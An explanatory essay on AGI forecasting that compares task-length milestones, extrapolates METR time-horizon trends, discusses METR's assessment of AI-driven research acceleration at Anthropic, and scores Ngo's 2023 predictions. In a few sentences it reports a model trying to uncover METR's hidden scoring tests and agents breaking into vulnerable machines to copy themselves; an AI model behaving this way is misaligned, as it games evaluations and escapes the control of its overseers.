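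OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). OpenAI gives no task length for this goal. Kahn explains that such a system could choose its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. If so, the main difference between the intern and the researcher is judgment, and a longer time horizon on well-defined tasks would not show that an AI had advanced from intern to researcher. OpenAI reported in September that high-level planning was still a minimal share of what its agents produced.

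### Eight-hour tasks and safety policies

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, has asked about an AI that succeeds on 80% of eight-hour tasks. This is the nearest of the milestones with a stated success rate. If the 80% horizon is again one-fifth of the 50% horizon, an AI that met this milestone would have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours.

AI companies have also used task length in their safety policies, which commit them to stronger precautions as their models become more capable. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy had a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks without help. Anthropic treated this as an early warning of more dangerous abilities, such as automating AI research. The policy set no success rate for the checkpoint. By METR's estimates, Claude Opus 4.6 should pass more than half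 of eight-hour tasks, but it reaches an 80% success rate only on tasks that take about an hour. Whether it had reached the checkpoint would depend on what counts as a wide range.

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, which concerns the speed of progress instead of the length of tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research and development at the company. The blogger thezvi summarises its main result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems). Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounted for most of the increase.

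METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded from the assessment and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### An investor's version of AGI

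*2026*, a January 2026 essay by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, claims that AGI has already arrived. It calls agents that work for long periods "functionally AGI" and defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out". Sequoia concedes that investors have no authority to propose a technical definition.

In its main example, a founder asks an agent to find someone for a job promoting a product to software developers. In 31 minutes, the agent searches for conference speakers, checks how active they are online, rules out those unlikely to change jobs, and drafts an email to the best candidate. Sequoia doesn't report how often agents succeed at such tasks, though it admits that they sometimes lose track of context or confidently go the wrong way.

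The 31 minutes are the agent's running time, but the essay then extrapolates METR's trend, which is based on how long people need for a task. It also says the trend shows what agents can do "reliably", although METR's headline horizons are for a 50% success rate. At the time, Sequoia thought agents could probably work reliably for about 30 minutes, which would put them below the 1-hour level on Ngo's scale.

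### Which milestones can anyone check?

| Milestone and kind of work | Task length | Success rate | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-month horizon (METR): software and research tasks | 167 hours | 50% | Measurement, with enough long tasks |
| Forecasting Research Institute's question | 8 hours | 80% | Measurement on an agreed set of tasks |
| Automated coder (AI Futures Project): all software engineering at an AI company | None in the definition; Kokotajlo's guess is one year | 80% in Kokotajlo's guess | What the company would choose |
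| Research intern (OpenAI): well-defined research under human direction | Includes "a few days" | None | OpenAI's own measurements |
| Automated researcher (OpenAI): deep learning and alignment research | None | None | OpenAI's judgment, unless it publishes a test |
| Former checkpoint (Anthropic): software engineering | 2–8 hours | None | Anthropic's own evaluations |
| "Functional" AGI (Sequoia): any work that needs figuring out | None | None | No test |

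Only the first two milestones can be settled by measurement, and the eight-hour one would be much easier to test. TH1.1 already had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but its longest took about 30 hours. To test for a one-month horizon, METR needs tasks that take several weeks, and Kwa and colleagues warn that very difficult realistic tasks often need human graders.

An automated coder is harder to confirm, because no company is likely to fire its engineers as an experiment, but outsiders could still look for signs of one. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend tracking how many researchers a company employs, how they spend their time, and how the company's research spending is split between staff and capital such as computing power. They argue that benchmarks may not reflect real automation, partly because most cover software engineering and leave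 out choosing research ideas. Companies could give the sensitive figures to auditors or governments instead of publishing them.

None of these milestones corresponds to a t-AGI level, which requires an AI to beat most experts at most cognitive work. The measurable milestones require an AI only to pass tasks, and a software result doesn't show how well it would do in other fields. In a follow-up to its 2025 paper, METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require seeing and using a computer screen. If that gap persisted, an AI with a one-month horizon in software would have a horizon of about two to four hours on those tasks.

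OpenAI's intern depends on people to define its work, whereas a t-AGI has to do the whole job. The AI Futures Project distinguishes its coder from AGI, which it defines, without specifying a task length, as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kwa and colleagues explain that a finite length would not suit this standard because an AI that succeeded at a given rate on every task experts can do would have an infinite time horizon at that rate.

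### Where do the lengths come from?

The required length has the least evidence behind it of any number in these definitions. METR can roughly estimate a model's horizon by testing it, but nobody has seen an AI replace a company's engineers and measured its horizon at the time.

Kokotajlo's revision shows that the evidence only loosely constrains the required horizon. He cut his by two-thirds because a model with a horizon of hours was more impressive than he had expected. In the same update he shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, citing METR's new measurements.

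Forecasters also disagree about the task length at which AI would start to speed up AI research. Kwa and colleagues expected substantial automation once horizons reached tens of hours. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) suggested that a substantial speed-up might begin at a horizon of one month, and neither figure comes from an experiment.

It isn't clear what a horizon of months or years means. METR points out that all its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves other people. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who gets none. METR had no tasks with repeated human feedback when it wrote this, so its data could not distinguish these two possibilities.

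If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, an error in the required length shifts a forecast only modestly. Kokotajlo's cut from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, which brings the forecast forward by about six months if each doubling takes four months, or 11 months if each takes seven.

Researchers could base these lengths on better evidence by measuring how much work AI saves at each horizon. METR suggests recording how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking results and doing the rest themselves, for tasks of different lengths and agents with different horizons. Screen recordings or logs from coding tools could provide the data. METR warns that doubling the horizon would not double the degree of automation, because an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

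METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) instead defines its milestone by the share of work that AI does, and criticises the AI Futures Project's model for depending too heavily on time horizons. Using a share of work avoids having to set a task length, but someone still has to decide how much of a research project each part represents.

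## How does a task length become a date?

Once a forecaster has chosen a task length for a milestone, the simplest way to date the milestone is to extend METR's trend:

date = start + doubling time × log₂(required length / current horizon)

The start is the release date of the model with the current horizon, and the logarithm is the number of times that horizon has to double. Going from a one-hour horizon to an eight-hour horizon takes three doublings, which would take a year at four months per doubling.

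Claude Opus 4.6, released in early February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The 50% horizon would have to double 3.8 times to reach a working month of 167 hours, and 7.4 times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. At four months per doubling, it would reach a working month in May 2027, 15 months after the model's release.

| Doubling time | 50% horizon of one month | 50% horizon of one year | 80% horizon of one month | 80% horizon of one year |
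|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | April 2028 | May 2030 | April 2030 | May 2032 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 | June 2028 | September 2029 |
| 3.6 months | March 2027 | April 2028 | March 2028 | April 2029 |

METR's original doubling time is seven months, and journalists reported 3.6 months for TH2. Requiring 80% success delays each date by one to two years, or more if the 80% horizon grows more slowly than the 50% horizon.

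METR made the same kind of extrapolation in March 2025 and expected a 167-hour horizon between late 2028 and early 2031, as Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reported. Many readers took this to mean that AGI was less than five years away. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected that the study showed little about AGI. The formula estimates when systems will reach a given horizon on tasks like METR's, and a forecaster still has to argue that this horizon amounts to AGI.

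### Which input moves the date most?

TH2 gives a newer starting point. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a work week. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If a work week is 40 hours, task length must double 2.1 times to reach a month of work and 5.6 times to reach a year.

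At four months per doubling, the new start changes neither date. The 50% horizon still reaches one month in May 2027 and one year in July 2028, because going from 12 hours to 40 in seven months is about one doubling every four months. At seven months per doubling, both dates come five months earlier, in November 2027 and December 2029. The two starting points come from different task suites, so the agreement at four months may be partly luck.

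The next table shows how far each input moves the date when we start from Claude Opus 4.6. The doubling time is four months except in the row that varies it.

| Input | Range | Shift in the one-month date | Shift in the one-year date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 3.6 to 7 months | 13 months | 25 months |
| Current 50% horizon | 66 to 5.3 hours (METR's 95% interval) | 15 months | 15 months |
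| Success rate | 50% to 80% | 13 months | 13 months |

Requiring a year-long task instead of a month-long one adds another 14 months. For a one-month horizon, all these inputs matter about equally. For more distant milestones, the doubling time matters most, because an error in it adds up with each doubling, while an error in the current horizon shifts the date by the same amount however far away the milestone is.

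The choice of tasks can matter even more. The success rates that OpenAI published for its researchers' own tasks imply a 50% horizon of roughly 2.2 hours in October 2026 and a doubling time of about five months. At that rate, the horizon would reach one month around the middle of 2029 and one year around the end of 2030, more than two years later than on METR's tasks. This is only a rough guide to how much later the same milestone could arrive in ordinary work.

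### Must growth be faster than exponential?

The formula assumes exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time. Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that growth must at some point become superexponential, so that each doubling takes less time than the last.

He defines a t-AGI much as Ngo does, as a system that can do basically everything professionals can do in time t or less, just as well and more cheaply. An AGI can do everything professionals can do, however long it takes them, so it is a t-AGI for every t and its horizon is infinite. An exponentially growing horizon is still finite on every date. So if AGI ever arrives, the horizon must have grown faster than exponentially before then.

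The conclusion depends on defining the horizon by comparison with people. METR defines it by which tasks an agent can do at all, and under that definition horizons could double steadily for a billion years without becoming infinite. Kokotajlo accepts this and concludes that either we define horizons so that growth must eventually speed up, or a system with some unknown finite horizon matches the best humans and counts as AGI.

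That finite horizon might not be very long. METR ignores failed human attempts when it measures the length of a task, which makes very long tasks look easier than they are. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but many skilled mathematicians had tried before him and failed. An AI that succeeded at half of all tasks that took successful people ten years might already do better than people, since most people who attempt such tasks may never finish them.

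Even if the argument is correct, it gives no reason to expect AGI sooner. Someone who thought a one-year horizon was enough for AGI should now forecast a later date, because the argument raises the requirement. An earlier forecast needs evidence that growth will speed up soon. If the horizon doubles every four months from GPT-6 Astra onward, with no speed-up, it reaches 80,000 hours, a 40-year career, in about April 2030. After that, the difference between a very long horizon and an infinite one hardly matters, because no person working alone could do a longer task.

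Kokotajlo came to put more weight on the intuition that going from one-hour to ten-hour tasks is harder than going from one-year to ten-year tasks, although both are tenfold increases. An agent that can plan, keep good notes and recover from errors for a year may need few new abilities to continue for ten years. Ngo believes that projects longer than a year nearly always split into parts, which also suggests that the later increase is easier. Nobody can test this yet because METR's tasks are too short.

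### What the data say about the curve

In March 2025, METR compared three curves on the horizons of models released since 2019. It chose an exponential because a straight line and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity on a particular date, both fitted much worse. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off. Horizons had shown no sign of slowing, and a logistic fitted only to its early part can put the ceiling almost anywhere.

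That comparison predates most of the data that suggest a speed-up, such as the shorter doubling times on TH1.1. Epoch AI found that a pair of straight lines best fitted METR's horizons since 2023, but several steadily accelerating curves also fitted well, so it could not determine a precise growth rate. A single change to a faster exponential and a continuing acceleration look much the same over three years but lead to very different forecasts.

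There is also a case for a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimates that horizons had been doubling every 3.5 months and expects a return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027, mainly because rapid growth in reinforcement learning can't last. A developer can increase this training quickly while it uses a small share of computing power. Suppose it uses 1 unit out of 100. A tenfold increase raises the total to only 109 units, but another raises it to 199. From then on, the training can't grow much faster than the company's overall supply of computing power.

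Compute had historically grown three- to fourfold a year, and horizons at about the same rate. According to the post, even this rate is unlikely to continue far beyond 2030, when further scaling would cost trillions of dollars. It describes 2024 and 2025 as an unusual period in which horizons doubled every 3.5 months instead of every seven. Over two years, the faster pace made horizons about ten times as long as the slower one would have, which amounts to about two extra years of progress.

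The 80% horizons provided some support for a slowdown. One reader commenting on the post noted that they had risen quickly up to o3 and then returned to about their earlier slope, while the 50% horizons kept rising quickly. However, Faisal reports a 3.6-month doubling time for TH2, which shows no slowdown at 50%.

The three dates below show how much the shape of the curve matters. All start from Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon and a doubling time of four months. The 10% in the second row is invented.

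| Curve | One month | One year | Ten years | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4 months | May 2027 | July 2028 | August 2029 | Never |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | March 2027 | November 2027 | May 2028 | June 2029 |
| 4 months until the end of 2026, then 7 months | August 2027 | September 2029 | August 2031 | Never |

The dates for a one-month horizon are five months apart, but those for a ten-year horizon are more than three years apart. On the accelerating curve, the doublings take 4 months, 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on. Infinitely many of these doublings take 40 months in total, so the curve reaches an infinite horizon on a definite date.

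### How AI research by AI changes the date

The doubling time might get shorter because AI systems help to build their successors. If AI makes research 1.5 times as fast, progress that took six months takes four. Better models then speed up research further, so in a forecast that includes this feedback, the doubling time depends on the models' abilities.

Feedback doesn't guarantee runaway growth, because easy improvements run out and each new one may need more research than the last. Progress accelerates by itself only if the extra research from better AI outweighs this growing difficulty. A July 2026 METR note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discusses a paper that models this condition.

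The AI Futures Model, from Kokotajlo's forecasting group, tracks *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method that get more out of it. The model converts the forecaster's guess at an automated coder's time horizon into an amount of effective compute and simulates when developers will reach it. In the simulation, effective compute grows faster as AI takes over coding and, later, choosing which experiments to run.

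The forecasters have become less confident in the time horizon as an input to the model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes two "huge weaknesses". The first is that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or even whether any finite horizon does. The second is that people disagree strongly about the extent to which horizons grow superexponentially as effective compute increases, which can change the date enormously.

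In that August update the forecasters therefore added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other, which they prefer, on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they extrapolate the doubling of uplift minus 1. Starting from an uplift of 1.5, three doublings give 2, then 3, then 5. They extend this trend until uplift reaches the level they expect of an automated coder.

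### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These forecasts need an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research. METR published one on 5 November 2026, after examining Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to thezvi, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power, algorithms and staff numbers, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the unreleased models included three that finished training between July and October.

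METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Most of the index's tests have clear goals and checkable answers. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR estimated the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

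METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it had lasted. METR guessed, with large uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

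Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains. In informal Slack polls and interviews, users of its best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR called the polls very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey that Anthropic used in a risk report, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Even if staff are right about their own tasks, the company may not be moving 12 times as fast. If a project's time is split evenly between coding and waiting for experiments, making the coding 12 times faster makes the whole project only about 1.8 times faster.

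Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages. The removed material included the evidence for ruling out training compute and METR's analysis of what might hold back further progress. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data for the next 12 months. However, it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

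Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, though he said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

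The assessment is the best outside evidence on the subject, but there are several reasons to doubt that progress in general has doubled in speed:

- The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists this among METR's own caveats.
- METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more impressive.
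- Much of the evidence comes from the unreleased models. Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest of them, was 1.7. thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in the rate.
- Naam's objection that benchmark trends exaggerate progress on real work applies here too.

The estimate could also be too low. If AI takes over more kinds of research work, progress may speed up again.

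By Naam's rule of thumb, the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the index, so at 29 points a year it would double about every two months instead of every four. If that faster rate had applied since Claude Opus 4.6, an 80% horizon of one year would arrive in December 2027 instead of September 2029. This is a generous assumption, because Anthropic's index is not identical to Epoch AI's and the doubling time reported for TH2 is 3.6 months, much longer than two. Dividing 3.6 months by 1.9 would count part of the speed-up twice, because public models released in 2026 already include some of it.

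### The newest dates

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone had sped progress up to 1.7 times its past rate. This follows from METR's figures, in which progress was 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounted for 80% of the 0.9 increase, or about 0.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

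The update focuses on the *superhuman AI researcher* (SAR), a more advanced milestone than the automated coder. A SAR arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers with no AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. In November, all the forecasters in the group expected one in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

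They compared several methods:

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's *research taste* (its judgment about which research to do) | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolation of the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much extra speed-up each point on the Epoch index brings | July or December 2027 |
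| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI that improves its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The February date moves later if the simulations must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026.

These methods share inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Two of them use staff reports like those METR considered very weak. The research-taste extrapolation and the filtered model both depend on METR's estimate for one company. If the true speed-up is 1.3, several of the dates move later together. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warned of possible modelling errors but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

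None of the methods in the table starts from a required task length. The dates are much earlier than a plain extrapolation of METR's trend gives. Kokotajlo guessed that an automated coder would need a one-year 80% horizon. To get there from Claude Opus 4.6 by the end of 2027, horizons would have to double about every two months. So a forecaster who accepts the 2027 dates must believe that horizons will grow much faster than METR has measured on public models, or that a SAR needs a much shorter horizon than Kokotajlo guessed.

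Some forecasts are slower. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. METR's simpler timelines model, which predates the assessment of Anthropic, predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032, though that isn't exactly the same milestone.

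A deliberate slowdown in AI development would delay all these dates by lengthening the doubling time in the formula. If the doubling time had risen from four months to seven when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a 50% horizon of one year would arrive in December 2029 instead of July 2028. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed.

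## How did the predictions of 2023 turn out?

We can now check Ngo's forecasts, unlike the newest ones, because their deadline has passed. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* he listed ten things that neural networks would do by the end of 2025, giving each a probability above 50%, and four things that the best humans would still do better. He first posted the list on Twitter in late March 2023.

Ngo relied mostly on intuition, informed by the t-AGI framework, and said he had used no inside information from OpenAI. His own estimates were mostly closer to two years, but he added nine months because other people would apply different standards. Few of the predictions came with a test, so whether many of them came true depends on how strictly we read phrases such as "human-level" or "publishable".

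### Work at a computer

Ngo's most ambitious prediction, that AI would beat any human at any computer task a typical office worker can do in ten minutes, failed. Manifold's market *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks* let people bet play money on an easier version, in which AI only had to do better than typical workers. The market's creator asked users for tasks that AI could not do, and it resolved to "no" on 17 January 2026.

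Manifold traders had expected this, putting the chance at 25% in January 2025 and 14% by August. One trader noted that leading models of 2024 had completed about half of a set of METR tasks lasting 4 to 15 minutes. But that is an average, and a single counterexample refutes a claim about every task. Another trader offered a task from his own job, adding auto-save to the column filters on a table. It took him five to ten minutes because he knew the code, and the market's creator agreed that it would count.

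Beating "any human" is an even harder standard. A trader in Manifold's *Neural Nets will beat any human on computer tasks* gave the example of guessing the US president's current location, where an AI can't beat the people who know it.

METR found much shorter horizons on tasks that require using a screen, which helps to explain the failure. If these horizons were still 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software in 2026, a 16-hour software horizon would correspond to only 10 to 24 minutes on screen tasks, at a 50% success rate.

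AI did better on apps. Ngo expected it to design, code and distribute whole apps without help, though not the most complex ones. This came true, at least for web apps. By the end of 2025, services such as Replit and Lovable could turn a written description into a simple web app and put it online, and METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about five hours, long enough to build a small app. The Bun port of May 2026 went much further, although Sumner planned it.

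Peer review is a closer call. Ngo predicted that AI would do better than most reviewers of scientific papers. Manifold's *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025* would settle the question by asking Ngo himself to compare AI with the median reviewer at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The market's creator, Jacob Pfau, split it into two parts:

- whether people prefer the AI's reviews when they don't know who wrote them
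- whether the AI is better at spotting important errors

The market would resolve to 50% if Ngo's answers differed. In August 2025 it stood at 73%. Pfau considered one preprint strong evidence on preferences, but the preprint didn't test error-spotting.

The traders disagreed mainly about what a reviewer is for. One argued that most of the value of peer review comes from catching the few papers with a serious hidden flaw. He compared an AI reviewer to a bomb detector that always reports "no bomb", which is almost always right but useless. Pfau replied that Ngo's wording compares AI with ordinary reviewers on ordinary papers, and that ordinary reviewers are not hard to match. After a quick look at reviews of papers that ICLR rejected in 2024, he thought more than a tenth of the reviews could have come from someone who had read only one page.

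Based on evidence from 2025, this prediction was partly correct. A year later, METR still found models worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a similar skill.

Ngo also predicted that AI would beat any human at writing effective multi-step plans for the real world. After this proved controversial, he narrowed it to say that AI would beat any one person across a wide range of fields, but not necessarily the best expert in each. For example, averaged over all the businesses that have hired the consultancy McKinsey, AI would write better business plans than any individual could. He added that writing a plan is of limited use, because the best plans are often to try something, see what happens and repeat.

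We can't judge this prediction because nobody appears to have run the comparison, which would require businesses to follow the plans. The prediction is plausible because language models have broad knowledge. But evaluation designs are also plans, and METR's staff found none of the ones that models wrote for them in 2026 useful.

### Stories, books and films

For fiction, Ngo expected "award-winning short stories and publishable 50k-word books". Whether an AI has written an award-winning story is in dispute. *'fiction by AI' tag*, a bibliography on the writer Gwern's website, lists Russell's 2026 article *AI Is Writing Prize-Winning Fiction*, about a winner of the 2025 Commonwealth Short Story Prize. If Russell is right, the short-story half of the prediction came true before the deadline, but proving that an AI wrote a particular story is difficult.

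AI could produce a book of the required length. In *Can You Vibe-Code a Novel?* (2025), a novelist who had always answered no to that question described using AI to make a book of just over 50,000 words, and changed the answer to "a meandering yes". *AutoFiction*, a later research project, put 41 AI-written books online and collected reviews, comments on individual paragraphs and reading times. Early readers found interesting descriptions and concepts, but also frequent shortcomings. The prediction was partly met if "publishable" means good enough for some readers, but probably not if it means good enough for an established publisher.

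Ngo first predicted that AI would generate coherent films of 20 minutes, then cut this to five, and kept going back and forth after seeing new AI videos. Video models in 2025 typically produced clips of less than half a minute, so a five-minute film required someone, or another program, to join many clips and keep the characters and plot consistent. People did make short films this way, but leaving the whole job to AI was harder. In 2026 one developer tried to have a language model make a feature film, and said in the discussion of *Can an LLM make a feature length movie on its own* that short films made with the same method had the same problems.

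Cristóbal Valenzuela, who runs the video-generation company Runway, gave a longer limit. Scientific American's *AI Video Streaming Is Coming. Will It Be Watchable?* quotes him as saying that 60 to 90 minutes of video with a consistent story was not yet possible but soon would be.

The five-minute prediction was partly met, because AI generated the pictures but people usually supplied much of the coherence. Ngo asked only for coherence, which a cartoon can have. The prediction would have failed if it had also required realism. Manifold's *Will AI generate realistic video of animal movement before 2026?*, which required five seconds of video that nobody could tell from real footage, resolved to "no". In April 2026, traders in Manifold's *Will an AI be able to generate a full high-quality movie* gave a 26% chance that AI could produce something like a big-budget film on request by early 2028.

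### Self-knowledge, replication and cooperation

Ngo predicted human-level situational awareness, meaning that an AI would understand that it is a neural network and how its actions affect the world. Chatbots in 2025 could explain both when asked, but agents often acted as if they didn't know, as o3-mini did in its idle run on Vending-Bench and GPT-5 did when it offered further help to a user who wasn't there. A person in the same position would have understood the situation, so the prediction was only partly met. In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to uncover the hidden tests that METR would use to score it, which suggests a much better grasp of its situation.

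Ngo expected AI to pass the 2023 version of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) autonomous replication tests by the end of 2025. These tests examined whether a model could obtain resources and copy itself to other computers without human help, and GPT-4 could not. ARC's evaluation team, which later became METR, has since moved on to other tasks, and there seems to be no published result for a late-2025 model on the original ones, so we can't judge this prediction either. Ngo also expected that AI would not be able to copy itself out of a secure server or hide from cloud companies looking for it. In 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, described agents that broke into vulnerable machines and copied themselves there in a minority of attempts.

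Ngo also predicted clear examples of emergent cooperation, in which several AIs share a workspace and a complex task, such as writing a 1,000-line function, and help each other without being trained to. In AI Village, a public experiment that began in 2025, models from different companies shared a chat and raised money for charity together. This probably meets the prediction, though outsiders can't confirm that the models weren't trained to cooperate, because developers don't publish everything they train their models on. The division of labour in most coding tools is weaker evidence because the software assigns the roles. The same is true of the Bun port of 2026, where Sumner assigned them.

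### Romance with chatbots

Ngo's only prediction about people was that 5% of American adults would report several romantic or sexual interactions with a chat AI, and that 1% would report a strong emotional attachment to one. Surveys disagree widely on this:

- In October 2025 the Institute for Family Studies' *Nearly a third of Americans have had a ‘romantic relationship’* (2025) relayed a survey in which almost a third of Americans reported an "intimate or romantic relationship" with a chatbot.
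- The American Planning Association cites a figure of 19% for adults who have talked romantically with an AI companion or know someone who has. The share who have done it themselves must be lower.
- The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found in June 2026 that 27% of adult internet users had used AI as a companion in the past six months, for purposes that included romantic chat. In a later summary of the poll, the Imagining the Digital Future Center reports that 9% had ever used AI for sexual chat or roleplay. If this means 9% of the companion users, it is only about 2.4% of adults online.

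The 2.4% leaves out romantic conversations that weren't sexual, so it doesn't contradict Ngo's 5%, but it makes the October figure of almost a third look far too high. The question's wording matters a lot. MaxR (2021) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus about customers of romantic AI companions before 2025, and the question was resolved as "ambiguous".

The 1% threshold for emotional attachment seems more likely to have been met. In the Elon poll, 39% of companion users agreed that AI understands them better than most people do. The prediction would fail only if fewer than about one companion user in 27 were strongly attached. Both halves of the prediction had probably come true by the end of 2025. The OECD's *AI Chatbot Romances Undermine Real-Life Relationships Among Young Adults* (2026) summarises a May 2026 report, which found that one in seven young American adults in committed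 relationships regularly had secret romantic chats with AI.

### What people would still do better

Ngo expected the best humans to remain better than AI, though much slower, at four kinds of work. He was right about all four at the end of 2025.

Novels are the easiest case. An AI whose 50,000-word novel is a "meandering" success is far from matching the best novelists, and early responses to *AutoFiction* don't suggest that this changed in 2026.

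He also thought people would be better at pursuing a plan robustly over several days. At the end of 2025, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours at a 50% success rate, and "robustly" suggests a much higher rate. People's advantage in software has since become less clear. The Information reported in 2026 that the newest models could finish tasks that take people about a week. On Vending-Bench 2, though, the best agents were still far behind a strong human strategy.

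Ngo also expected humans to remain better at scientific breakthroughs, although he predicted that neural networks would have proved at least one new theorem. They met this low bar in 2023, when Google DeepMind's FunSearch, in which a language model writes programs and an automatic check keeps the best ones, improved on the best known solution to a problem in combinatorics. Larger hopes were not met by the end of 2025. Jessica Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, records a forecaster who gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 2025. OpenAI expected only "very small discoveries" from AI in 2026. AI produced much stronger mathematics that year than this suggests, so Ngo's claim about theorems became outdated sooner than the other three.

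Robots had not caught up with people at typical manual work. The critic Gary Marcus, whom Taylor also quotes, expected household robots in 2026 to be "all demo and very little product".

### The score

The last column of the table shows how much each result depended on the length of the work.

| Prediction for the end of 2025 | Verdict | Importance of length |
|---|---|---|
| AI has human-level situational awareness | Partly met | None |
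| AI writes better plans than any human | Cannot be judged | Small |
| AI reviews papers better than most reviewers | Partly met | Small |
| AI designs, codes and distributes whole apps | Met | Large |
| AI beats anyone at any 10-minute computer task | Not met | Small |
| AI writes award-winning stories and publishable books | Partly met | Large for books |
| AI generates coherent 5-minute films | Partly met | Large |
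| AI passes the 2023 replication tests | Cannot be judged | Large |
| Americans report romance with chatbots | Probably met | None |
| AIs cooperate without training for it | Probably met | None |
| The best humans write better novels | Correct | Large |
| The best humans pursue plans over days better | Correct | Large |
| The best humans make better breakthroughs | Correct | Large |
| The best humans do manual labour better | Correct | None |

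Of the ten predictions about AI, we can judge eight. Three were met, four were partly met and one failed. Counting each partial success as half gives five out of eight. Ngo gave each prediction more than a 50% chance, so he should have expected more than four of the eight to come true.

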